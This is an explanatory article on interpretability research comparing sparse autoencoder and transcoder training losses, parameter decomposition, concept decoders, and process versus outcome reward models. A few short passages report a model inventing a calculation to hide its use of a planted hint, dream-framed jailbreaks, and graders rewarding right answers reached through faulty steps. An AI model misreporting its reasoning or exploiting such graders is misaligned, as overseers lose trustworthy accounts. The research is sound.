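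Braun and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, just before layer 10, where the direction along which the activations vary most has little effect on the predictions. When they replaced the model's values along this direction with values from other text, at every position after the first token, the predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 directions of greatest variance. The local SAE still reproduced this direction faithfully. On a map of both SAEs' features, one region of features pointing away from this direction contained 593 from the local SAE and 2 from the hybrid.

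Local training also tends to split features more finely than the predictions require. At layer 6, the local SAE had separate features for the word "by" in "led by", "stop by", "Posted by" and several other phrases. The hybrid's features for "by" were active in a broad range of contexts.

The argument against the end-to-end loss is that many different activations can lead to the same predictions. For example, the later layers of GPT-2 small rescale their input before using it, so an SAE can shrink the activations with little effect on the model's output. At layer 6, the end-to-end SAE's reconstructions were on average 31 per cent as long as the original activations at positions after the first token, against 92 per cent for the local SAE. Shrinking may be harmless, but the end-to-end SAE also reproduced the direction of the activations less well. In the worst case, its features would describe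 computations in the later layers that the original model doesn't perform.

### The GPT-2 small experiment

Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They judged the results by the increase in *cross-entropy*, the standard loss for next-token prediction, when the SAE's output replaced the activations. GPT-2 small's own loss was 3.139. An increase of 0.145 means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 13.5 per cent on (geometric) average. At layer 6 they compared three SAEs with similar increases:

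| SAE | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Hybrid | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For the same increase in loss, the end-to-end SAE needed about 40 per cent as many active features as the local one. With the same number of active features, the end-to-end and hybrid SAEs caused less than 45 per cent of the local SAE's increase in loss. Layers 2 and 10 gave similar results.

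Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long with the new losses. Doubling the local SAE's training data or enlarging its dictionary to 76,800 features made no noticeable difference, so the advantage of the new losses seems to come from the losses themselves rather than from the extra compute.

The end-to-end SAE's errors at later layers were much larger than the local SAE's, even though its final predictions were equally good. And when Braun and colleagues trained it again with a different random seed, which changes the starting parameters and the order of the data, it learned quite different features. Both results suggest the concern about alternative routes is justified. If many sets of features preserve the output equally well, low KL divergence is weak evidence that any one of them describes the model's own computation.

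The hybrid fixed most of this. Its errors at later layers were extremely similar to the local SAE's, and its features were similar from one seed to the next, while it kept most of the reduction in active features. Its features were also at least as easy to interpret, as measured by how well a language model could predict their activity from a short description. But the hybrid adds local targets back at the later layers, which reintroduces some of the original problem, because the SAE may have to reproduce later activations that don't affect the output. It also has an extra coefficient to tune, $\beta_l$, which Braun and colleagues set to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10.

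### A short correction at the end of training

The longer training time kept most researchers from adopting end-to-end losses. Each end-to-end training step needs a pass through the original model, another through the altered one and a backward pass to compute gradients. With local training, researchers can use one set of recorded activations for several SAEs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, estimates that end-to-end training of six SAEs at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much language model compute as local training.

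Karvonen instead trained SAEs locally and switched to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens, 5 per cent of the total in the main experiment:

$$L_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{MSE} + \alpha \cdot KL\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{KL}$$

The two terms can differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000, so the program recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch to give them equal weight. This short stage removed 20 to 50 per cent of the increase in cross-entropy that the SAE caused.

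On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, local training with a short correction matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 or 160 active features per token, and took about half the time. At 20 active features it did worse, though the loss was still falling when training ended. At 160, even purely local training did as well as end-to-end training or slightly better. The end-to-end baseline used KL divergence plus the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer throughout. Braun and colleagues tested neither this version nor the short correction, so the experiment doesn't show that a short correction would match their hybrid.

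Still, it suggests that local training was less far off than the GPT-2 results made it look. Karvonen also tried a *rank-2 adapter*, which can change each of the SAE's weight matrices along only two directions. It achieved more than half of the improvement from adjusting the whole SAE. Small corrections placed after the SAE achieved about 60 per cent of that improvement, but added almost nothing once the SAE had been through the final stage. All of these methods seem to fix the same simple error. Such small changes could hardly have helped this much if local training had found thoroughly unsuitable features.

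The older SAE design may also explain part of the original gap. Braun and colleagues used the penalty on strengths, which causes shrinkage, and Karvonen suggests that such SAEs can gain more from a KL loss than TopK SAEs can.

The conclusion applies only to cross-entropy. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs had similar cross-entropy to SAEs that were trained locally and then corrected, but did notably worse on several tests of the features themselves. Two SAEs can therefore have different features but score the same on the global measure, and a short correction probably keeps most of the features that local training found.

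### Testing what the features are good for

These tests come from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of eight measures that they applied to more than 200 SAEs. One of them, *loss recovered*, is a rescaled version of the global measure:

$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal cross-entropy, $H^{*}$ is its cross-entropy with the SAE in place, and $H_0$ is its cross-entropy with the layer's activations set to zero. An SAE can get a high score even when it causes a sizeable loss of performance. For example, if zeroing the activations raised GPT-2 small's loss to 10, the local SAE in the table above would score about 0.98.

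Most of the other measures test whether single features, or small groups of them, correspond to recognisable concepts:

- *Sparse probing* tests whether one feature is enough to detect a property such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review.
- *RAVEL* tests whether changing some features can make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there.
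- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession, and tests whether switching off a few features removes the bias.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) tests whether switching off the features for one category harms the detection of that category only.
- *Feature absorption* occurs when a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails on some words because a more specific feature has taken them over.

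Karvonen and colleagues found that, at the same number of active features, better reconstruction didn't reliably lead to better results on these tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes, did slightly worse on reconstruction but scored best on five of the eight measures.

The short KL stage had mixed effects. For SAEs with the older penalty, sparse probing and RAVEL improved while SCR got worse. For TopK SAEs the changes were smaller and less consistent, with gains on SCR and TPP and losses on RAVEL and on the removal of unwanted knowledge. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose applied the same stage to *transcoders*, which predict a layer's output from its input. They report that it can improve the model's performance with a transcoder installed, but the sparse probing scores of their ordinary transcoders barely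 changed. At the four layers they tested, the scores went from 69.4 to 69.1, 60.3 to 60.4, 64.7 to 66.4 and 74.7 to 74.5.

Some of the mixed results may be noise. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). With 500 features switched off, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. TPP was also unreliable with 20 features switched off, the setting in Karvonen's main results. When Chanin trained four similar SAEs from three seeds, a different one scored best with each seed. The SCR and TPP results are therefore weak evidence for or against a KL loss. RAVEL's overall score varied by only about 0.2 per cent when Chanin repeated it on the same SAE, so its results deserve more weight, but one design gained on it and the other lost.

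### Low error with the wrong features

Researchers can check an SAE's features directly against the true ones if they generate artificial activations from features they have chosen. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put 3,200 random feature directions into a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them very common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 per cent.

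Even perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, as Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A small example shows why. Take two true features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, that never occur together, and an SAE with the following encoder and decoder:

$$W_E = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_D = \frac{1}{3}\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

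The first true feature activates the two learned features with strengths of 2 and 1, and the decoder turns these back into exactly $(1, 0)$. The second works the same way. The reconstruction error is zero, but both learned features are active for each true feature, and neither learned direction matches a true direction.

Allowing only one active feature would rule out this solution. More generally, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are an optimal solution when they are so sparse that two are almost never active at once, if the dictionary is large enough and the directions don't overlap in the wrong way. Real activations seem far less sparse.

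Too strict a limit causes a different problem. Suppose the two true features occur together 80 per cent of the time and each occurs alone 10 per cent of the time, always with a strength of 1. If the SAE may use only one feature per input, a dictionary with the two true directions has a squared error of 1 whenever both occur, or 0.8 on average. A wrong dictionary, with the first true direction and a blend of both, has an average error of only 0.05, because it makes an error only when the second feature occurs alone. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found this effect in trained SAEs. When they had to use fewer features than were really active, they had a lower reconstruction error than an SAE built from the true features. Researchers don't know how many features are active in a language model, so they can't be sure of avoiding this.

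Training can also get stuck. In an example from Tang and colleagues, two true features again never occur together, and the SAE has two learned features but may use only one at a time. One learned feature is active for both true features and outputs their average, $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, while the other is never active. The squared error is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for each true feature, 1 in total, although a perfect solution exists. No small change to the encoder or decoder lowers this error, much as neither component in the earlier example could gain by changing its data format alone. A common remedy is to restart inactive features with new values. Tang and colleagues got a lower final loss when they did this while training an SAE on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

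How often SAEs fail depends heavily on the test data. Tang and colleagues tested SAEs on a benchmark with 1,000 true features in 768 dimensions, which is much less crowded than the one above. By a strict criterion, a TopK SAE recovered 84.9 per cent of the features, while an SAE with the older penalty recovered none. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. One SAE design with a more flexible encoder reconstructed activations better there by exploiting the overlap between feature directions, without learning the true features.

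A global loss doesn't solve this problem. If an SAE reproduces a layer's activations exactly, the later layers receive the same input and the predictions don't change, so every wrong dictionary with zero reconstruction error also has zero KL divergence. The KL loss can also be low for dictionaries that reconstruct the activations badly, so on its own it narrows down the features even less. In practice, the error is never zero and the SAE has to leave something out. The KL loss can still help here, because it favours leaving out what the output doesn't depend on.

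Evidence from real models is consistent with this. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, loss recovered was close to the reference. But for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features closely matched a feature in the reference SAE, rising to 29 per cent with 50 million tokens. This comparison measures how similar the features of two SAEs are, not whether they are correct, but where the features differ, at least one of the SAEs must be wrong.

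Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations with parts of them held at or near random values. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well short descriptions predicted a feature's activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. The comparison is a little less damning than these scores suggest, because feature directions could still adapt in the version that reconstructed activations best. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which left up to 36 per cent of their squared length free to change. One SAE design reproduced 58 per cent of the variance with completely fixed directions, against 85 per cent after full training. Even so, good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

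A different local target may help more than a global one. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active at once. This made most neurons easy to interpret and provided known directions to look for. They then trained an SAE to reconstruct one block's output and a transcoder to predict the same output from the block's input. The average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder, even though the SAE's dictionary could have represented the true directions exactly. Both targets are local, but the transcoder has to reproduce the block's computation as well as its result. On Tang and colleagues' artificial benchmark, however, a transcoder recovered only 23.6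 per cent of the true features, far fewer than the TopK SAE.

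## Interpreting every layer at once: accumulated errors and compensation

An SAE at one layer leaves the rest of the model unchanged. To account for everything a model does, researchers would need an interpretable replacement at every layer, and each replacement would receive the earlier ones' errors as part of its input. Training all the replacements together on the final output can hide these errors, because later replacements can learn to cancel them.

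Most attempts replace only part of each layer. A layer in a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both read from a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*, and add their output to it. Researchers usually replace an MLP with a transcoder, and a model whose MLPs have all been replaced with transcoders is called a *replacement model*.

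### How errors spread and cancel

Suppose the residual stream is a single number, starting at 10. The first MLP adds half of its input, which makes 15, and the second adds a fifth of its input, which makes 18. If a transcoder replaces the first MLP and adds only 4, the stream is at 14. Even a perfect copy of the second MLP then adds 2.8 instead of 3, so the result is 16.8 and the error has grown from 1 to 1.2.

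If both transcoders train together on the final number, the second can learn to add two sevenths of its input. It then adds 4 to the 14 and produces exactly 18. But this transcoder is a bad copy of the second MLP. Installed alone, it receives 15, adds about 4.3 and produces 19.3.

Real networks have more layers for errors to pass through. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. Small errors in each block can build up over 16 layers and 4 rounds of refinement and substantially change the picture, so the evaluation also compares finished images for 512 prompts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses *reconstruction* for how well each transcoder matches its own MLP and *replacement* for how well the whole replacement model matches the original. Replacement matters because researchers make changes in the replacement model to learn what the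 same changes would do in the original.

Researchers who study one prompt at a time can avoid accumulated errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes how this works with *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. The researcher runs the original model on the prompt, keeps its attention patterns fixed, and adds a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder missed. The replacement model's activations then match the original's exactly. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because a poor transcoder would produce the same match with larger corrections.

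### The same transcoders under three conditions

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues tested directly for compensation. They used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and replaced its MLPs with transcoders that had 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer. All the transcoders trained on the same global loss, the KL divergence at the model's output. Only the conditions of training differed:

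- With *clean input*, transcoders replace all four MLPs, but each reads the residual stream as the original model computed it.
- With *propagated error*, transcoders replace all four MLPs and each reads the altered stream, including the errors of earlier transcoders.
- In the *single-layer* condition, a transcoder replaces one MLP at a time and the other three stay in place.

Transcoders that copied their MLPs exactly would do equally well in all three. Bushnaq and colleagues tested each set under the other conditions too, and compared them with their own method, which splits up the model's weights. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy, which was 2.71 for the original model:

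| Method | Training condition | Tested in the same condition | Tested in another condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | Clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with propagated error |
| Transcoders | Propagated error | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean input |
| Transcoders | Single layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four inserted |
| Parameter decomposition | Random and adversarial ablation | – | About 0.32 to 0.42 in all three conditions |

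An increase of 0.18 lowers the probability of the correct next token by about a sixth on average, while an increase of 2.9 to 3.5 divides it by 18 to 33. The same transcoders can therefore look like a good account of the model or a useless one, depending on their input. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

Transcoders trained with propagated error learn both to reproduce the MLP's computation and to correct for earlier transcoders, as in the example with the number 14. Training on clean input prevents this kind of correction, but one transcoder can still supply what another regularly leaves out, because all four outputs add up in the residual stream. Training only on clean input also doesn't prepare the transcoders for altered input.

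Transcoders trained on a single layer had no partners to compensate for, and they held up best in the unfamiliar condition. They still did markedly worse together than alone because their separate errors accumulated. Every loss in this experiment was measured globally, so the place of measurement can't explain the differences. The differences depended on how much of the model the researchers replaced during training and what each part received as input.

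The parameter decomposition gave steady results but not the best ones. With 16 active features, transcoders trained and tested on clean input raised the loss by 0.23, while the decomposition raised it by about 0.42. Bushnaq and colleagues expect a faithful method to have this disadvantage, since a method that can't compensate will do worse than one that can. That is plausible, but the steadiness may instead come from how the decomposition was trained. It was trained on many random mixtures of altered and unaltered weights, some of which resemble the test conditions, while each set of transcoders was trained in only one condition. Transcoders with equally varied training might have been steadier too.

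Training transcoders on the output also made their features harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Transcoders with the usual local reconstruction loss scored about as well as the parameter decomposition once weakly active parts were filtered out. Transcoders trained on the output scored lower.

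### Do repeated runs find the same parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained each method with five random seeds. They matched every feature in one run with the most similar feature in another and averaged the cosine similarities, where 1 means that the directions are identical:

| Method | Training target | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | Local reconstruction | 0.81 |
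| Cross-layer transcoders | Local reconstruction | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | Final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Final output | 0.35 |
| Parameter decomposition | Final output, with ablations | 0.48 and 0.52 |

Each part of the decomposition has one write direction and one read direction, so the decomposition has two scores. Before training, both are about 0.13.

Compensation between layers can't explain the drop from 0.81 to 0.44, because the per-layer transcoders in the third row were trained in the single-layer condition. The output loss itself seems to allow many different solutions, as it did for the end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 small.

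Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this seemingly strong argument for local training. Anyone searching for the model's "true" mechanisms assumes that there is a single correct set. But there may be many ways to divide a network that are all faithful to it, just as neural networks may be easy to train precisely because many different parameter settings work equally well. In that case, low agreement between seeds would not be a flaw. High agreement also doesn't prove that the features are correct, since a local loss can lead every run to the same wrong answer. All else being equal, they would still prefer a consistent method, but they consider faithfulness more important.

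### Splitting up the model's own weights

A transcoder is a new network with its own parameters, so it can compute things that the original MLP doesn't. *Parameter decomposition* removes much of this freedom by dividing the original weights into parts. Most of a model's parameters are in matrices, and the method writes each matrix $W$ as a sum:

$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each term, or *subcomponent*, measures how strongly its input points along one direction, $v_c$, and writes a corresponding amount of another direction, $u_c$. When all the subcomponents are switched on, they add up to the original model. In the 2025 version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq and colleagues trained for this with a loss on the mean squared difference between the sum and the original weights. The 2026 version also adds the remaining difference as an extra term, which makes the sum exact.

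The sum alone doesn't say where to divide the matrix, just as 10 can be 7 + 3 or 12 − 2. The method therefore looks for parts that the model can do without on most inputs. A small network predicts the *causal importance* $g_c$ of each subcomponent for each input, from 0 (dispensable) to 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A necessary subcomponent always stays at full strength, while a dispensable one can end up at any strength. One loss penalises changes to the model's output under this random *ablation*, and another pushes the importances towards zero.

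Switching off all the dispensable parts together would be simpler than ablating them at random, but it isn't a strict enough test because it misses parts whose effects cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent raises the model's score for the word "he" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Random ablation sometimes removes only one, so both count as important.

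Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme case in the 2026 paper. For every text in the training data, someone could invent a component that reproduces the model's output on that text, then add a last component to make the total equal the real weights. With only the invented component for a given text left on, the output matches the model's perfectly. The decomposition is a lookup table of the training data and explains nothing about how the model works. Random ablation reveals this failure because it leaves the components for other texts partly on, and they interfere with the output.

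#### A "layerwise" loss measured at the output

Randomly ablating every matrix at once gives a noisy training signal. The 2025 version therefore adds what Bushnaq and colleagues call a *layerwise* loss, where $W'^{\,l}$ is the ablated version of the weights in layer $l$:

$$L_{\text{layerwise}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} D\left( f(x \mid W^1, \dots, W'^{\,l}, \dots, W^L),\; f(x \mid W) \right)$$

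Only the change to the model is local, so the name could easily mislead. $D$ compares the final outputs, using KL divergence for language models. If the subcomponents sum to the real weights, this loss is a special case of the full loss, where the random numbers leave every other layer intact. It should therefore have little effect on which decomposition is best.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the method to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about the basketball player Kobe Bryant and one about the golfer Tiger Woods. So little text leaves most of the model unused, and training can write new computation into the unused subcomponents. The new circuit may be smaller than the original model's, which the minimality penalty favours, but it doesn't explain the original model. To make this harder, the paper added losses that ablate a random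 selection of layers, so that no subcomponent can depend on the others always being there.

They found 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. When they suppressed the matching directions in the original weights, the probability of the right sport fell, and unrelated examples were largely unaffected. This is a better test than reproducing the output, because it checks whether the subcomponents predict the effect of a change to the original model.

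Their simpler experiment shows that a decomposition can have a low output loss and still differ substantially from the original model internally. They decomposed a two-layer model that had learned to find an earlier token and copy the one after it. The decomposition's output was almost identical to the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.0001, but the divergence between the two models' first-layer attention patterns was 0.385. The difference may be harmless, since the task depends on attention from only one position in that layer.

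#### Searching for the worst ablation

Random ablation rarely finds the most damaging combinations, because the effects of hundreds of subcomponents with random strengths tend to average out. The 2026 version, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, therefore also searches for the dispensable subcomponents' strengths that change the output most, and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

Bushnaq and colleagues used it to divide 24 matrices, including those in the attention blocks, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were in use after training, and an average of 205 were active for each token. Cross-entropy rose from 2.71 to 2.84 under random ablation and to 2.99 when each subcomponent's strength was set to its importance. The original model had reached 2.99 after only 9.4 per cent of its training, so the decomposition still misses a good deal of what the model learned.

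The decomposition also avoided splitting features ever more finely. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries used nearly all the extra entries. Although the decomposition was trained only on the output, its error in the model's internal activations was 0.41, not far above the 0.33 of a version also trained to reduce this error.

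It remains vulnerable to a search for damaging ablations. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so ablating some combinations of supposedly dispensable parts can wreck the output. Complete robustness may be an unrealistic requirement, because a long enough search can add up tiny, accidental effects from parts that hardly matter in normal use. But Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness researchers need to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

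### Mixing original and replacement layers

Another way to discourage compensation is to make replacement layers work alongside original ones during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) began by training small language models on Python code and, to make them simpler, forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, so they can't replace the models that people use.

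To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with *bridges* between the two. A bridge before each attention block and each MLP translates the existing model's activations into the sparse model's and back. One loss is local and penalises errors in these translations. Two others are global. For these, one model starts the run, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model finishes. The losses measure the KL divergence between the resulting output and the existing model's output.

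Ideally, training would cover every mixture of the two models. A network with eight blocks has $2^8 = 256$ of them, and only 14 switch between the models exactly once. Gao and colleagues approximate the full set by training on mixtures with a single switch. A sparse block can't easily rely on a later sparse block to correct its errors, since an ordinary block may come next.

The bridges let the researchers test the sparse model's explanation on the ordinary one. They found a number in the sparse model that indicated whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark, changed it, and translated the change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The results, which Gao and colleagues call preliminary, suggest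 that the two models store some of the same information in corresponding places, but the ordinary model could still use a different circuit to compute it.

#### Explaining only what fine-tuning changed

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, applied similar losses to a smaller problem. They compared a base model with a version further trained to reason at length before answering. At each layer they kept the base model's MLP and added a transcoder to supply only the difference between that MLP and the reasoning model's. The training loss combined errors in the activations at every layer, KL divergence at the output, and bridging losses in both directions.

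For the pair with seven billion parameters, the base and reasoning models' top predictions for the next token differed 39.2 per cent of the time. Giving the base model's MLPs to the reasoning model reduced this to 28.5 per cent. Adding transcoders reduced it to 13.6 per cent with an average of 0.1 active features per token, and to 9.2 per cent with an average of 10. Fine-tuning the MLPs directly, without requiring the result to be interpretable, reduced it to 8.5 per cent.

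Hu and colleagues checked for compensation by installing only the first few replacement layers, the last few, or just one. If later layers had been correcting the errors of earlier ones, some of these partial versions should have done worse than the complete one. They all did better, and the fewer layers were replaced, the closer the output was to the original. Good results are expected when the first few or last few layers are replaced, because the bridging losses train the model on those mixtures. The single-layer results are stronger evidence against compensation, because most of those mixtures switch from original layers to a replacement and back, and weren't part of the training.

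A result from the replacement model also held in the original. Hu and colleagues identified 5,623 features, about 2.5 per cent of the total, as the source of the reasoning model's tendency to write "Wait" and reconsider. Removing them from the replacement model cut the frequency of "Wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved response length. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26 to 20 per cent on the fourth, a set of competition mathematics problems. Counteracting the same features in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses, though accuracy fell somewhat more.

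This is good evidence that the features correspond to something real, but most of the model remains unexplained, including the base model's MLPs and the changes that fine-tuning made to attention. The difference between two related models is much easier to capture than a whole MLP, so this success doesn't show that bridging losses would work as well for full replacement.

#### Passing the target backwards

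In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) link the layers without running many mixtures. They train the last layer's features on the model's output, then train each earlier layer's features to predict which features will be active in the next layer, and how strongly. Only the last layer's target is global, but the chain of local targets starts from it. Training took about 1.5 times as long as for ordinary SAEs and less than half as long as for end-to-end ones.

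The features of neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than with other methods, as expected, because the method trains for this, so Kaneko and colleagues rely more on experiments that change or remove features. When they steer the model through its features at every layer, errors accumulate again because each layer adds its own approximation error and passes it on. To keep this from distorting comparisons, they adjust the steering so that each method changes the output by the same amount.

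### Predicting behaviour instead of rebuilding the model

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an *encoder* to read the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reduce them to 16 active concepts per token out of 32,768. A second language model, the *decoder*, receives only these concepts and has to predict the next stretch of text. The method doesn't put anything back into Llama. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about Llama, such as what it assumes about a user. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

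This global target is unusual because it doesn't require the concepts to reproduce any activations, or even the model's own predictions. The decoder first learns to predict ordinary web text instead. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the model's predictions, but the concepts stopped improving earlier.

The decoder can reveal things that the model doesn't report about itself. In one test, Huang and colleagues asked the model for a large prime number and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked the model whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint much more often than the model did. In another test, they used *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. When the prompt presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder identified the trick about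 50 per cent of the time, while every other method stayed below 30 per cent.

Some of the best results came from removing the 16-concept limit after training and giving the decoder the full activations. On a more complicated jailbreak, this more than tripled the success rate. But without the limit, a person can no longer trace an answer to a short list of concepts, which was the limit's purpose.

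The concepts were not clearly better than those from local training. Their interpretability scores levelled off at around 72 to 144 million training tokens, as did those of SAEs trained on KL divergence, while ordinary SAEs with 50 active features kept improving and overtook them. When Huang and colleagues planted a concept in the model's activations, the ordinary SAE also found more directly relevant features. They suggest that KL objectives may be too easy to satisfy, which leaves little to learn from further training.

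A correct prediction also doesn't show why the model behaved as it did. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the safety of users, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept related to legal matters was among the most active for 48 of the 50 requests. This supports the decoder's answer only weakly, because the concept's description also includes full stops and references to future events, so the concept could be active in many kinds of text. The model could also represent legal risk without acting on it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for a refusal is hard to test.

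They had better evidence about a simpler error. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and about 30 per cent of the decoder's explanations referred to the model processing times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake, so an experiment on the model itself supports the decoder's explanation.

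## Grading reasoning steps or final answers

When a language model writes out its reasoning on a maths problem, people can check the steps without looking inside the network. Checking every solution by hand would take too long, so researchers train a second model, a *grader*, to score solutions. In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N solutions to a problem and the grader picks the one with the highest score.

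An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a grader that learns from labels showing whether each solution's final answer is correct. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a grader that learns from labels on the individual steps. Both can read the steps, so an ORM may still learn to judge them.

### A right answer from two wrong steps

Maya buys 3 packs of 8 pencils and gives 4 pencils away. To find how many she has left, the correct working is 3 × 8 = 24 and 24 − 4 = 20. Suppose a model writes this instead:

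| Step | Correct? | Label for an ORM | Label for a PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 26 | No | 1 | 0 |
| 26 − 4 = 20 | No | 1 | 0 |

The two errors cancel out, so the final answer is right and the ORM's label for the whole solution is 1. An ORM that reproduced its labels perfectly would give this solution the highest score, while a perfect PRM would give it the lowest.

To rank whole solutions, researchers either multiply the step scores from a process reward model (PRM) or take the lowest one. A solution with step scores of 0.1 and 0.2 would get 0.02 from the product and 0.1 from the minimum. The choice made little difference for Lightman and colleagues, whose PRM picked a correct answer to 78.2 per cent of problems with the product and 77.6 per cent with the minimum.

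Language models sometimes reach the right answer through a wrong step. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. Their model correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day. To find the number for two days, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

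In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran the first careful comparison of outcome and process feedback on a language task. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome feedback, they had the model write 96 solutions to each training problem and trained it on those with the right final answer, over several rounds. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people.

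Each model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers took the most common final answer or used a grader to choose. People also checked the steps of 200 correctly answered problems per model for mistakes:

| Feedback to the model | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers (%) | Correct answers with faulty reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Most common | 23.5 | 19.8 |
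| Process | Most common | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Process | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Process | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Both kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers, although the outcome labels were much shorter, at one to four tokens per problem compared with hundreds for a written solution. But the models given outcome feedback more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. The size of this difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent figure would be 7.9 per cent if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

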